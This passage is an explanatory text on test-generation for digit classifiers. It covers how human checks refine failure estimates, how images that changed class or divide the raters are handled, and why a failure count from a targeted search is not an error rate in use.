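The same 100 human checks now give an interval of about 156 to 204. If the judge is poor, the two groups will contain similar shares of true failures, and the interval will be about as wide as before. The judge's mistakes can't bias the estimate, because people's answers still determine it.

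### Images that changed class or divide the raters

Suppose that, of the other 55 images sampled in the same invented run, 30 clearly show a different class from the seed, 15 show no class at all, and the raters can't agree on the remaining 10.

The 30 images that changed class are valid, but their expected labels are wrong. The tester should replace these with the labels that people gave and compare the new labels with the classifier's answers. Suppose the classifier got 4 of the 30 wrong, for example by answering 7 for a 9 that had become a 4. The sample then contains 49 true failures instead of 45, and the estimate for the run rises from 180 to 196. Reporting the 45 and the 4 separately helps, because only the 45 reflects how well the generator preserves labels. Anyone who retrains the classifier on these images must also use the new labels, or it will learn to label 4s as 9s.

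How to treat the 10 disputed images depends on what the raters disagree about. If some see a 4 and others a 9, both answers are defensible, so neither is evidence of a fault, but an answer of 7, which no rater gave, is wrong. VLTest similarly accepts a set of correct answers, such as synonyms, to questions about photographs. If the raters disagree about whether an image shows a digit at all, more ratings may settle it. If more ratings don't settle it, the image should stay in a separate "unclear" category. The disputed images could add at most 40 to the estimate for the run, if all 10 were counted as true failures.

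Ambiguous images can still be used to test a classifier's confidence. A classifier that gives the label 4 a score of 0.99 when half the raters see a 9 is overconfident, even though 4 is an acceptable answer.

### Why the count is not a failure rate

An estimate of 180 true failures doesn't measure how often the classifier will be wrong in use, because the search was designed to find mistakes and kept only the images on which the classifier's answer changed. Running the search for twice as long, or from twice as many seeds, could double the number without any change in the classifier.

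Dividing by the number of images the search generated doesn't solve this. If the run decoded 40,000 images, 180 true failures would be 0.45 per cent, but the fitness function steered the search towards the decision boundary, so most of those images came from near it. Users don't choose their images this way. The count also leaves out wrong predictions that match the seed's label, which raters could find only by checking a sample of the images not counted as failures.

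Random sampling from a generative model comes closer to giving an error rate. Byun and colleagues sampled 300,256 random digits from a VAE and found 663 failures that were realistic and correctly labelled, about 0.22 per cent of the digits sampled. This rate applies only to digits generated by that VAE. Measuring the classifier's error rate in use requires a random sample of the images it actually receives, labelled by people.
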